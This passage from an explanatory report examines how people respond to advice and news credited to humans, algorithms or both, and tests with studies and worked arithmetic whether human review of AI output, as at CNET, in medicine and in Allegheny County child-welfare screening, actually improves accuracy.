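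Participants were also about 5 percentage points less likely to switch for each additional 10 points of confidence in their first answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Many were evidently too confident about football, since their first answers were right less often than a coin toss would have been.

### When there is little aversion to remove

Darrah, Cheung and colleagues set out to show that hybrid advice can reduce algorithm aversion. They describe two studies in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, an abstract from TeaP 2026, a conference of experimental psychologists. They gave all participants the same advice and changed only its label. They also gave participants feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect, because earlier research had found that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

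Participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to the same advice from a human, so the aversion did not appear. They gave hybrid advice no more weight than algorithmic advice, and describing the hybrid in different ways did not change this. According to the researchers, people discounted advice less once they believed an algorithm had produced at least part of it.

This reverses the pattern in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, where the AI became acceptable once a human made the decision. For numerical estimates, the human adviser may be the one who benefits from mentioning an algorithm. Darrah and colleagues preregistered both studies and describe them as well powered, which makes the absence of aversion more convincing. But the abstract gives no effect sizes, so the hybrid could still have a small advantage over the algorithm.

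If a hybrid label works only by removing aversion to algorithms, it can't raise the weight people give an algorithm's advice above the weight they give the same advice from a human. In Hou and Jung's third experiment, participants moved 61% of the way toward the AI's suggestions, 69% toward the experts', and 41% toward a fellow worker's. Adding an expert's name to the AI could therefore increase the movement by at most 8 percentage points, and adding a fellow worker's name could not increase it at all.

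A label could exceed this limit if people believed that a human and an algorithm are better together than either is alone, and acted on that belief. Participants in Cillo and colleagues' experiment expected the hybrid to be more accurate, but they did not use it more.

These results may not apply to patients, who may fear that an algorithm will overlook what is special about them. Someone forecasting an election has no reason to fear this. Kornowicz and Thommes used heart disease cases, but their participants were judging strangers, and Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge had also found people willing to accept a medical AI for somebody else. In the meta-analysis described by the American Marketing Association, people preferred human advice when they had to act on it, which is another reason not to assume that aversion to algorithms has disappeared everywhere.

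A company can test whether its customers are averse to algorithmic advice before it pays anyone to review its forecasts. It could show some customers an accurately labeled forecast from an algorithm, show others an equally good forecast from a human expert, and compare how far each group moves toward the advice. If customers move as far toward the algorithm's forecast as toward the expert's, there is no aversion to remove, and a reviewer would be worth paying only if she improved the forecasts.

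## News articles credited to a journalist and a machine

In medicine and banking, a human's name is meant to make up for what people dislike about an algorithm. In news, many readers suspect journalists of political bias and may think a machine is more neutral, so crediting the algorithm might also offset their distrust of the journalist.

Frank Waddell, a communication researcher at the University of Florida, tested this idea in an experiment published in 2019. According to Price (2020), in *Adding algorithms in the newsroom can help build trust*, 612 people read a political news article from either Fox News, an American channel with a mostly conservative audience, or MSNBC, one with a mostly liberal audience. The byline credited a journalist, an algorithm or both. Participants saw less bias in the article when the byline named both than when it named only one, and credibility was also highest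 with the joint byline.

Waddell's explanation in University of Florida's *AI Research Shows Automated Journalism More Trusted When Paired With Human Touch* is that readers associate algorithms with less bias but still want a human touch. The idea that they want a human touch comes from his earlier work. In one experiment, 182 people read an article by either a human or a "robot journalist". They trusted the robot less, apparently because it seemed less human, and he concluded that people still largely see news writing as "a human's job", according to University of Florida's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms*.

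The algorithm's contribution to credibility in the 2019 experiment was indirect. Naming an algorithm made the article seem less biased, and people who saw less bias found the article more credible. Waddell assigned the bylines at random, so the experiment is good evidence that naming an algorithm reduced perceived bias. The link between perceived bias and credibility is only a correlation. Someone who already agrees with an article may find it both fair and credible, whatever the byline.

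### Does a machine make the news seem less biased?

Later results give less reason to expect a benefit. In *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, Waddell (2025) mentions his similar 2019 study on fiscal politics, in which the joint byline reduced perceived bias only among strong conservatives. Crediting an algorithm may therefore help mainly with readers who already distrust journalists. For *Man vs. Machine?*, Tandoc, Lim and Wu showed articles by a human, a machine or both to 420 people in Singapore and found no overall difference in how credible the three sources seemed.

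Waddell's 2025 paper tests the first link again, though without a joint byline. In July 2023, 820 Americans read an article about the weather or the stock market. The byline was either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some versions only reported figures, while others also drew political conclusions from them, for example that high temperatures were evidence of climate change.

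This time, crediting the algorithm did not make the article seem less biased. On a scale from 1 to 7, perceived bias averaged 3.11 for the algorithm and 3.22 for the reporter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Credibility averaged 5.04 for the algorithm and 5.24 for the reporter, a small but significant advantage for the reporter. The results were similar for the political and purely factual versions.

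Waddell's estimates also show how little the indirect effect was worth. Naming the algorithm changed perceived bias by −0.09 points, and each additional point of perceived bias went with 0.43 points less credibility:

indirect effect on credibility = (−0.09) × (−0.43) ≈ +0.04 points

The direct effect of naming the algorithm was −0.27 points. The indirect gain would not have offset this loss even at the top of its confidence interval, 0.15 points.

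The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. The 2025 articles didn't carry a channel's name, so readers had less reason to expect a slant that an algorithm could correct. The word "algorithm" may also have come to mean something different to readers. When Waddell ran his first experiment, newsrooms mostly used algorithms to collect data and fill in templates for sports, weather and financial reports. By July 2023, many people had heard of ChatGPT and its invented facts.

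Many readers also fail to notice bylines. In the 2025 experiment, some participants read an instruction that told them who had written the article, and at least 97% of them could later say whether the author was a human or an algorithm. Without the instruction, no more than 53% could. The reporter's advantage in credibility appeared only among people who had read the instruction. Adding a machine to an ordinary byline may therefore have little effect, good or bad.

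### How readers interpret a joint byline

Jia, Appelman and colleagues (2024), in *News bylines and perceived AI authorship*, tested several ways of describing the collaboration. They showed 269 Americans the same article about the safety of the sweetener aspartame. The byline credited a "staff writer" alone, artificial intelligence alone, or a staff writer with an "artificial intelligence tool", "artificial intelligence assistance" or "artificial intelligence collaboration".

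Mentioning AI lowered the credibility of the source and the author, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved*. Only about 54 people saw each byline, too few to reliably rank the three that credited both a journalist and AI. Participants also estimated what percentage of the work the AI had done, and those who gave higher estimates found the article less credible. Steve Bien-Aimé, one of the researchers, said the important thing was "how much work they thought the human did".

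This fits the idea that people care whether a human has really examined the matter, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the percentages were participants' own guesses of the AI's share. Some participants disliked the writing and blamed AI for it even when the byline named only a staff writer, so disliking the article could have led people to guess a higher share.

A second paper from the same experiment examined what participants thought the bylines meant. Their answers varied widely, according to *Readers struggle to understand AI’s role in news writing, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025). Some imagined that a journalist had typed in a few keywords and an AI had assembled the article from the internet. Others thought the journalist had written nearly everything and used AI to check facts or improve the wording. Many assumed a human had taken part even when the byline named only an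 AI.

The "staff writer" byline also caused confusion. It gave no name, so some participants suspected that it concealed an AI. Articles that mentioned AI were therefore compared with one that some people already thought was partly AI-written, which may have made the effect of mentioning AI look smaller than it is. None of the joint bylines named a journalist, though doing so might have helped some of them.

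Participants who knew more about how news is produced were more likely to believe that AI had done most of the writing. If that holds generally, a vague joint byline will reassure these readers least. General attitudes to AI did not significantly affect how people interpreted the bylines.

Readers seem to object more to an article's origin than to its text. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), people rated articles written by journalists, written with AI assistance and generated by AI about equally for credibility, readability and expertise.

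### What "AI-generated" means to readers

Social media companies often use a simpler label, "AI-generated", which mentions no human. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, examined what people assume when they see this label. In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans judged 16 headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT had written some versions of the headlines and humans the others.

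Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones, by 0.23 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" reduced perceived accuracy and willingness to share by a combined average of 0.17 points. The reduction was about the same for true and false headlines, so the label did not help people tell them apart. Ratings of human-written headlines fell about as much when the researchers wrongly gave them the AI label.

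The penalty was less than a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline as false. Other experiments have found a larger penalty for AI. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle showed 734 people a science article for *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship*. Those who thought an AI had written it found it less credible than those who thought a human had (*d* = 0.36).

In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some of about 3,000 American and British participants what "AI-generated" meant. These are the effects of the label compared with no label, again on scales from 1 to 6:

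| Explanation of "AI-generated" | Effect on accuracy and sharing ratings |
|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | Not significant |
| A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft | Not significant |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

People who received no explanation reacted as if AI had done everything. Once they learned that a journalist had played a substantial part, the penalty for AI-generated headlines largely disappeared, even if AI had written the first draft. Those headlines then did about as well as unlabeled ones, which people probably assume are human-written.

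Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers take the label "AI-generated" to mean full automation without human supervision. They have good evidence that readers assume full automation of the writing. When they asked people what the label meant, the highest-rated answer was that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a scale from 1 to 7). But people tended to disagree that AI had also chosen the topic (3.29), so they did not imagine a newsroom without humans. None of the explanations they rated mentioned whether anyone had checked the finished article. The experiment varied how much of the work the journalist had done, which leaves open whether readers would accept a fully AI-written article if an editor had reviewed it.

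This may also explain why Altay and Gilardi's participants assumed more automation than the readers of the aspartame article did. A reader can believe both that an AI wrote every word and that a human told it what to write and looked at the result.

### Disclosing AI use and human review together

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested disclosures that mentioned a human check, though mostly outside journalism. Their 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, compared people and organisations that disclosed using AI with others that did not. Those that disclosed it were trusted less in every experiment. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less if AI had helped with grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after learning that the designer used AI.

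The researchers then tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the AI's output. People who used this wording were still trusted less than people who disclosed nothing, but mentioning a human review may have been better than mentioning only the AI.

*The transparency dilemma* attributes the loss to doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether using AI is a proper way to do the job. These doubts differ from the worry that an algorithm makes mistakes or overlooks someone's circumstances. A student who thinks professors should grade essays themselves may object to a professor using AI even if she believes her grade is right, and a promise that the professor looked over the grades would not fully answer her objection. This could also explain why family doctors lost approval when they advertised using AI for paperwork.

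*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on News Credibility and Media Ethics* reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 1,200 people. Bylines that mentioned AI assistance caused a small loss of trust, and an explicit notice that the article was "AI-assisted; editor verified" reduced that loss. The study appeared with a little-known publisher and needs repeating, but it is compatible with Schilke and Reimann's findings, because a notice of human review can reduce a loss of trust without preventing it.

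Hiding the AI is also risky. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. But a publisher that cared only about trust would also consider how likely exposure was. If exposure reduced trust one and a half times as much as disclosure, for example, hiding the AI would still lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below two in three.

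### CNET's finance articles

CNET, an American technology news site, disclosed its use of AI where few readers would see the disclosure, and another publication exposed the practice. In November 2022 CNET began publishing AI-drafted articles on basic personal finance questions under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers who clicked on the byline found a notice that "automation technology" had generated the article. The notice, which Talking Biz News reproduces, also described the article as "thoroughly edited and fact-checked by an editor on our editorial staff".

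After the website Futurism drew attention to the articles in January 2023, CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, changed the byline to "CNET Money" and moved the notice to where readers could see it without hovering over the byline. In a statement quoted in MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*, she explained that each article's human editor shared the byline. She assured readers that an editor with "topical expertise" had reviewed, fact-checked and edited every story before publication.

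According to Talking Biz News' *Why CNET is experimenting with AI to write stories*, Guglielmo preferred to call the process "AI assist". The original notice had described articles that a machine generated and a human edited. Her description was probably more reassuring, since the human-led label did better in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) examined one of the articles that Guglielmo had highlighted in her defence of the project, an introduction to compound interest. It found these errors:

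| What the article stated | What is true |
|---|---|
| A deposit of $10,000 at 3% interest earns $10,300 in the first year | It earns $300, for a total of $10,300 |
| A car loan of $25,000 at 4% costs a flat $1,000 in interest per year | The interest falls as the borrower repays the loan |
| A one-year certificate of deposit, a type of fixed-term savings account, compounds only once | Some compound daily or monthly |

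The mistake about car loans is larger than it may look. If the borrower repays the $25,000 in equal monthly instalments over five years, the total interest is about $2,625. A flat $1,000 per year would come to $5,000.

CNET corrected the article after Futurism asked about it. The correction covered five errors, according to Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles*, including one that confused two ways of stating an annual interest rate. The errors were basic, but the article was for beginners, who were the least likely readers to notice them.

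CNET's finance team then audited all the AI-assisted articles. Guglielmo said there were 77, about 1% of what CNET published in that period. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that 41 of them were corrected. Guglielmo said that a small number needed substantial correction and that several others had minor issues, such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language.

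Some articles also contained phrases copied from other publications. Guglielmo said that either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the similarities. She paused the project until CNET felt confident that its tool and editorial process would prevent "both human and AI errors", according to Thorbecke in *Plagued with errors*.

### What the notice promised and what the review caught

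In its notice, CNET promised that an editor would thoroughly edit and fact-check each article. According to Guglielmo, the editors also wrote the outlines before the AI produced its drafts, then expanded and edited those drafts. If so, they had every opportunity to change the articles, and the joint label was accurate about who had taken part, though much less accurate about how thoroughly the editors had checked the articles.

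CNET later corrected at least 41 of the 77 articles (53%) for problems the review had missed. These problems included vague or copied wording, so 53% is not a rate of serious errors. The audit covered only AI-assisted articles, so it does not show that human-written ones would have done better. Editors may have introduced some of the mistakes in their own additions.

The corrections don't show how many errors the editors caught in review. Finding out would require comparing the AI's drafts with the published articles, and CNET released only the articles. The editors may have removed many errors and still left too many. Readers could not judge how well the review worked, although European law exempts some AI-written text from disclosure if a human has reviewed it.

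In the audit, the finance team found many of the errors it had earlier let through, so it probably didn't lack the knowledge to catch them. By then the editors knew that there were mistakes to find and that outsiders were watching. The site had sometimes published as many as 12 of these articles in a day, which may have left the editors little time for a careful first check.

Checking a machine's draft also differs from ordinary editing. Gizmodo points out that an editor can usually assume a human writer has tried to get the facts right, but must question every phrase of an AI's text. Futurism compares CNET's editors to the safety drivers in self-driving cars, who tend to lose concentration when they have nothing to do. Neither publication observed the editors at work, so these explanations of the errors are plausible but not established.

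CNET's owner, Red Ventures, had a financial reason to publish quickly. The Verge reported that the company designed articles to rank highly in Google searches and earned fees when readers signed up for financial products through its links. Industry estimates put the fee for one credit card signup at about $250, and one newspaper report put it as high as $900. An article could earn these fees even if it explained interest incorrectly. According to Futurism, a source who had attended a meeting at Red Ventures told The Verge that the company knew the AI invented facts and copied text. If that is true, the company was relying on its editors to catch problems it expected.

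The case provides little evidence about whether the notice persuaded anyone. At first, readers had to click on the byline to see it, and Waddell's participants often missed even a byline in plain view. Many of CNET's readers probably assumed that "CNET Money Staff" were people and didn't know that a machine had helped write the articles.

In June 2023 CNET announced a policy that no story would be produced entirely by an AI tool, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023). This rule alone would not have prevented the earlier errors, because CNET said human editors had worked on all 77 articles.

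## Whether human adjustment makes algorithmic predictions more accurate

A human reviewer improves on an algorithm only if she fixes more mistakes than she introduces, although participants in the forecasting experiments expected a human and an algorithm together to be more accurate than either alone. A reviewer can miss mistakes, as happened at CNET, where editors could change anything in the AI's drafts and errors still reached readers. She can also introduce mistakes by changing something that was right.

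### How review can raise the error rate

Suppose an algorithm decides whether moles need to be removed, and a dermatologist reviews every answer. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly changes. The final errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she added:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

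Suppose the algorithm is wrong about 10% of moles, and the dermatologist corrects 30% of its errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 moles, the algorithm gets 100 wrong. She corrects 30 of those, leaving 70, but she also changes 45 of the 900 correct answers, which makes 115 errors. Her review raises the error rate from 10% to 11.5%, even though she is six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

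Six times is not enough because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones. Review lowers the error rate only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*:

| Algorithm's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to change a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

A dermatologist who improved an old program's results may therefore worsen a better program's results without becoming any less skilled. Her overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. In the example, only 30 of 75 were. About half of the bankers' overrides were right, so the bankers were about as accurate as the AI.

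The same dermatologist's review could improve accuracy more if the clinic sent her only the moles that the software is more likely to get wrong. If the software is wrong about 30% of those, and she still corrects 30% of its errors and makes 5% of its correct answers wrong, her review reduces the error rate on them to 24.5%. However, she may also find these moles difficult and do worse on them than these rates assume.

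The formula counts all errors equally, but missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. A reviewer who catches a few melanomas but causes many unnecessary removals could be worth having even if she raises the error rate. If a reviewer never changes anything, *d* and *f* are both zero, and the advice is exactly as accurate as the algorithm alone, even though it carries a doctor's name.

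### Adjusting predictions of students' test scores

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people make an algorithm's predictions more accurate by adjusting them. They used a task from Dietvorst and his co-authors, in which people predict how American high-school students ranked on a mathematics test. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, saw nine facts about each of 20 students, such as favourite subject and family background. Before each set of five students, they chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person.

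Participants knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers selected the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles for the same student. For 108 participants, the recommendation became their prediction. The other 184 could change it as much as they liked. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy, but nobody received feedback on their accuracy during the task.

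| | Result | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the algorithm when they could not adjust** | 66% of choices | *p* < 0.0001, compared with 50% |
| **Increase when they could adjust** | 7 percentage points | *p* = 0.01 |
| **Average error without and with adjustment** | 17.4 and 18.0 percentiles | *p* = 0.04 |
| **Adjusted recommendations with smaller and larger errors** | 64% and 60% | *p* = 0.02 |
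| **Average change to those they adjusted, for smaller and larger errors** | 11.3 and 9.6 percentiles | *p* < 0.001 |
| **Average final error after advice from a human and from an algorithm** | 17.7 and 18.3 percentiles | Not significant |

People preferred the algorithm even when they had to accept its answer, so there was no algorithm aversion to remove. The option to adjust made the algorithm more popular, but that increase is less certain than its *p*-value suggests. A *p* of 0.01 is about what one gets by treating all 1,168 choices as independent, but each person made four of them, and some people always chose the algorithm. Choosing a source also mattered less in the group that could adjust, because the researchers randomly overruled 40% of that group's choices and participants knew this.

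The loss of accuracy was small, about 3% of the average error. But the people who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them, and at the end they were more confident in their predictions than the people who could not change any (48 versus 41 out of 100, *p* = 0.008).

Participants were also less likely to adjust the recommendations that were furthest off, and made smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake", but it is hard to see how they could have succeeded. A "large" error was one of at least 26 percentiles, and such errors presumably arise when a student does much better or worse than the profile suggests. Participants had only the same profile that the model used, so they had no way to tell that a student was unusual. The finding also rests on about five students, because everyone judged the same 20 and the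 large errors were the least accurate quarter of recommendations.

In the experiment by Dietvorst and his co-authors, letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised accuracy mainly because more people then used the model instead of their own, less accurate forecasts. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the model, so using the model more could not raise accuracy, and the adjustments lowered it. A company whose staff would otherwise ignore a good algorithm might sensibly let them adjust it, even though their changes will make its predictions slightly less accurate.

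The study bears only indirectly on the dermatologist who checks a patient's result, because the person taking the advice was also the human in the loop. The 7-point increase measures how much people like having control themselves, not how they respond to someone else's review. A professional reviewer may also know more about the subject than a student in Zurich knows about American schools, or have information that the algorithm lacks. But experts tend to give advice less weight, and Sele and Chugunova think their participants may have been more accurate than experts for that reason. In a blog post about the study, they write that the balance between uptake and accuracy will depend on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the monitor is, and whether she can see and understand the algorithm's inputs.

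### Automation bias and the urge to contribute

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the information to catch them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes automation bias as following an algorithm's recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. The person may not have noticed or considered that information. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to act because the algorithm raised no alarm, as when a dermatologist overlooks a melanoma that the software did not flag. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a false alarm, for example by removing a mole although the patient's file shows that it is harmless.

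Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that complex tasks and time pressure can worsen automation bias, and that people who expect to be held accountable for their decisions show less of it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in mock criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgments.

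Automation bias lowers *d* in the formula, and other habits raise *f*. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, people have a need to contribute, and despite good intentions they worsen decisions that the AI got right. Someone whose job is to review an algorithm may feel that she isn't doing it unless she sometimes changes something.

People who adjusted a recommendation changed it by about 0.9 percentiles less when it came from the algorithm, which Sele and Chugunova see as a sign of automation bias. The term fits only loosely, because participants had no information that contradicted the algorithm, and adjusting made predictions worse on average, so leaving the recommendations alone was usually sensible.

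### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is very similar to Cohen's *d*. A positive *g* means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
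|---|---|---|
| **Combination and humans alone** | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| **Combination and the better of humans or AI** | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| **The same, for decisions** | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| **The same, for creating content** | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| **The same, where humans alone beat AI** | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| **The same, where AI alone beat humans** | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

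The first two rows are easy to confuse. A hospital could truthfully tell patients that the software makes its doctors more accurate, even if the software alone would be more accurate than the doctors using it.

Tasks that involved creating content, such as writing a text or making an image, were more promising than tasks that involved making a decision. The difference between the two was significant, although the average gain on content-creation tasks was not.

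The last two rows matter most for a reviewer. One research team tested people on several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. For pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

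The formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on birds, since the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. On hotel reviews, where the error rate rose from 27% to 31%, they must have changed more than 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and a larger share if they also corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

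Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, did not significantly improve the combination. Vaccaro and colleagues think it might help more to divide the work, so that the AI handles only the parts it does better. Only three of the experiments assigned parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not significant.

These figures are best treated as a historical baseline. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only seven months before that period ended. As AI improves, more tasks should move from the row where humans are better to the row where AI is better. The comparison with "the better of humans or AI" also assumes that an organisation knows which is better, but it may not know until it has tested both.

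Newer medical studies support the same conclusion, though less strongly. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial using five cases about what to do next for a patient, such as whether to order a biopsy now or later. The 46 doctors who used a chatbot did about as well as the chatbot alone.

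Pooling separate human and AI judgments has worked better than having people adjust algorithmic predictions. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of humans and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because the two make different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancel out. With pooling, nobody has to decide when to overrule the AI. The tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues studied has a similar advantage.

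### Would patients do better without the doctor?

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors. Its opening appears in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. Emanuel and his co-authors argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking. These include taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect that where AI is consistently better than doctors, a doctor who corrects it will make its decisions worse. They predict that such AI will be ready for some, perhaps many, kinds of work by 2030.

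Medical Economics describes three comparisons of AI with doctors or ordinary care. OpenAI's model o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors, given 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as doctors, at 19.1% lower cost. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

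Most of this evidence compares AI with doctors working alone, so it does not test the claim about doctors who use AI. Some of the comparisons also gave the AI an advantage. The doctors in the Microsoft study had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and much of the other evidence comes from simulated patients, as the essay acknowledges.

Emanuel and his co-authors base their claim about doctors who use AI on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and the 2025 review of clinical studies. The meta-analysis supports the claim, but most of its experiments were not medical. The review found that the doctors did not improve the AI's performance, but not that they made it worse. Either result counts against a hospital that advertises a doctor's review as improving diagnoses.

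The arithmetic of review supports the essay's argument less than one might expect. If an AI misdiagnoses 40% of complex cases, a doctor would improve its results if she were just over 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. But she would have to find the correct diagnosis, which is harder than changing a yes to a no, and doctors who rarely find it on their own may not often find it when reviewing the AI. The argument gets stronger as the AI's error rate falls.

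Emanuel and his co-authors also expect doctors' skills to deteriorate as they rely on AI, and cite specialists whose own performance declined after they used AI for colonoscopies. Less skilled reviewers catch fewer errors, so this deterioration could further reduce the value of review.

Some of the essay's writers would profit if regulators accepted its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which uses AI to provide primary care, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a partner at an investment firm with health care holdings, and that the essay is an opinion piece, although a press release called it a peer-reviewed study. These interests are a reason to check how the writers selected their evidence, but they don't affect the results of the meta-analysis, which other people conducted.

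The American Medical Association rejected the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that doctors have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. That week the association released a framework that lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology as lasting duties of a doctor. The Medical Republic reports that Whyte conceded on LinkedIn that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but replied that "medicine is not a collection of tasks".

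Whyte defends doctors but doesn't dispute that AI may be more accurate. The question about chest pain concerns what patients will accept, and a doctor's sympathy or sense of responsibility may matter a great deal to them. But a patient who reads that a doctor has checked her result will probably think the check makes the result more likely to be right, and Whyte offers no evidence that it does.

### Call workers who overrode mistaken risk scores

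The best evidence for human review outside the laboratory comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. People there phone a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. Since August 2016 an algorithm has given the workers a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. Workers need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call with a very high score. The workers make the decision, so they are algorithm-assisted experts.

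Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the program had been calculating some scores from wrong inputs. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history might look as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but their choices matched its scores more closely afterwards. They investigated 71% of families who should have received the highest-risk flag, up from 58% before the tool.

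But workers did not follow the scores blindly. When the screen displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, since more than half of the underestimated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Even when the program had understated a high-risk child's score by more than 12 points, workers were about as likely to investigate as when the displayed score was correct.

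Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families the program had wrongly flagged as highest-risk, compared with 66% of all flagged families, so they resisted some false alarms. But Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and found hints that a wrong flag made workers more likely to investigate than they should have been. There were only 41 such cases, too few to be sure. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report, which may have made it easier to go along with the flag.

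The second analysis also found that the workers reduced a racial gap in the tool's recommendations. With the tool's help, they investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the tool alone had selected the reports with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%.

The fault did not affect scores at random, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The study shows that the workers caught many of the errors of a faulty tool, but not that they were more accurate than a properly working one. Catching those errors was still useful, because software faults are common and a reviewer who simply approved each score would have accepted all of them.

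### Information the algorithm lacked

The call workers succeeded where the participants in Zurich failed, and the most obvious difference between the two groups is the information they had. The workers had the caller's account, which the algorithm did not use. They could also open the county's records, which still showed a family's correct history when the program had replaced it with zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access, and the time to use it, key factors.

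Experience may also have helped, since many of the workers had learned to reach a judgment from the records before there was a score. The tool's simplicity could have mattered too, because it showed a score without the reasons for it. With a list of inputs, workers might have noticed the fault, but they might also have decided that they no longer needed to look at the records themselves. The researchers could only study what had already happened, so they could not tell which of these conditions made the difference.

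In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in Colorado. The teams who decided which families to investigate could look up a risk score for only some of the 4,681 children in the trial. Those children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the rest, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

The teams seem to have achieved this by becoming better at recognising which children were in danger for reasons not reflected in the score. They did not achieve it by investigating more of the children with high scores. Among the families they investigated, the share of children with injuries rose from about 6% to 11%. They also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams the effort of piecing together a family's history,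 so they could give more attention to the new report. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

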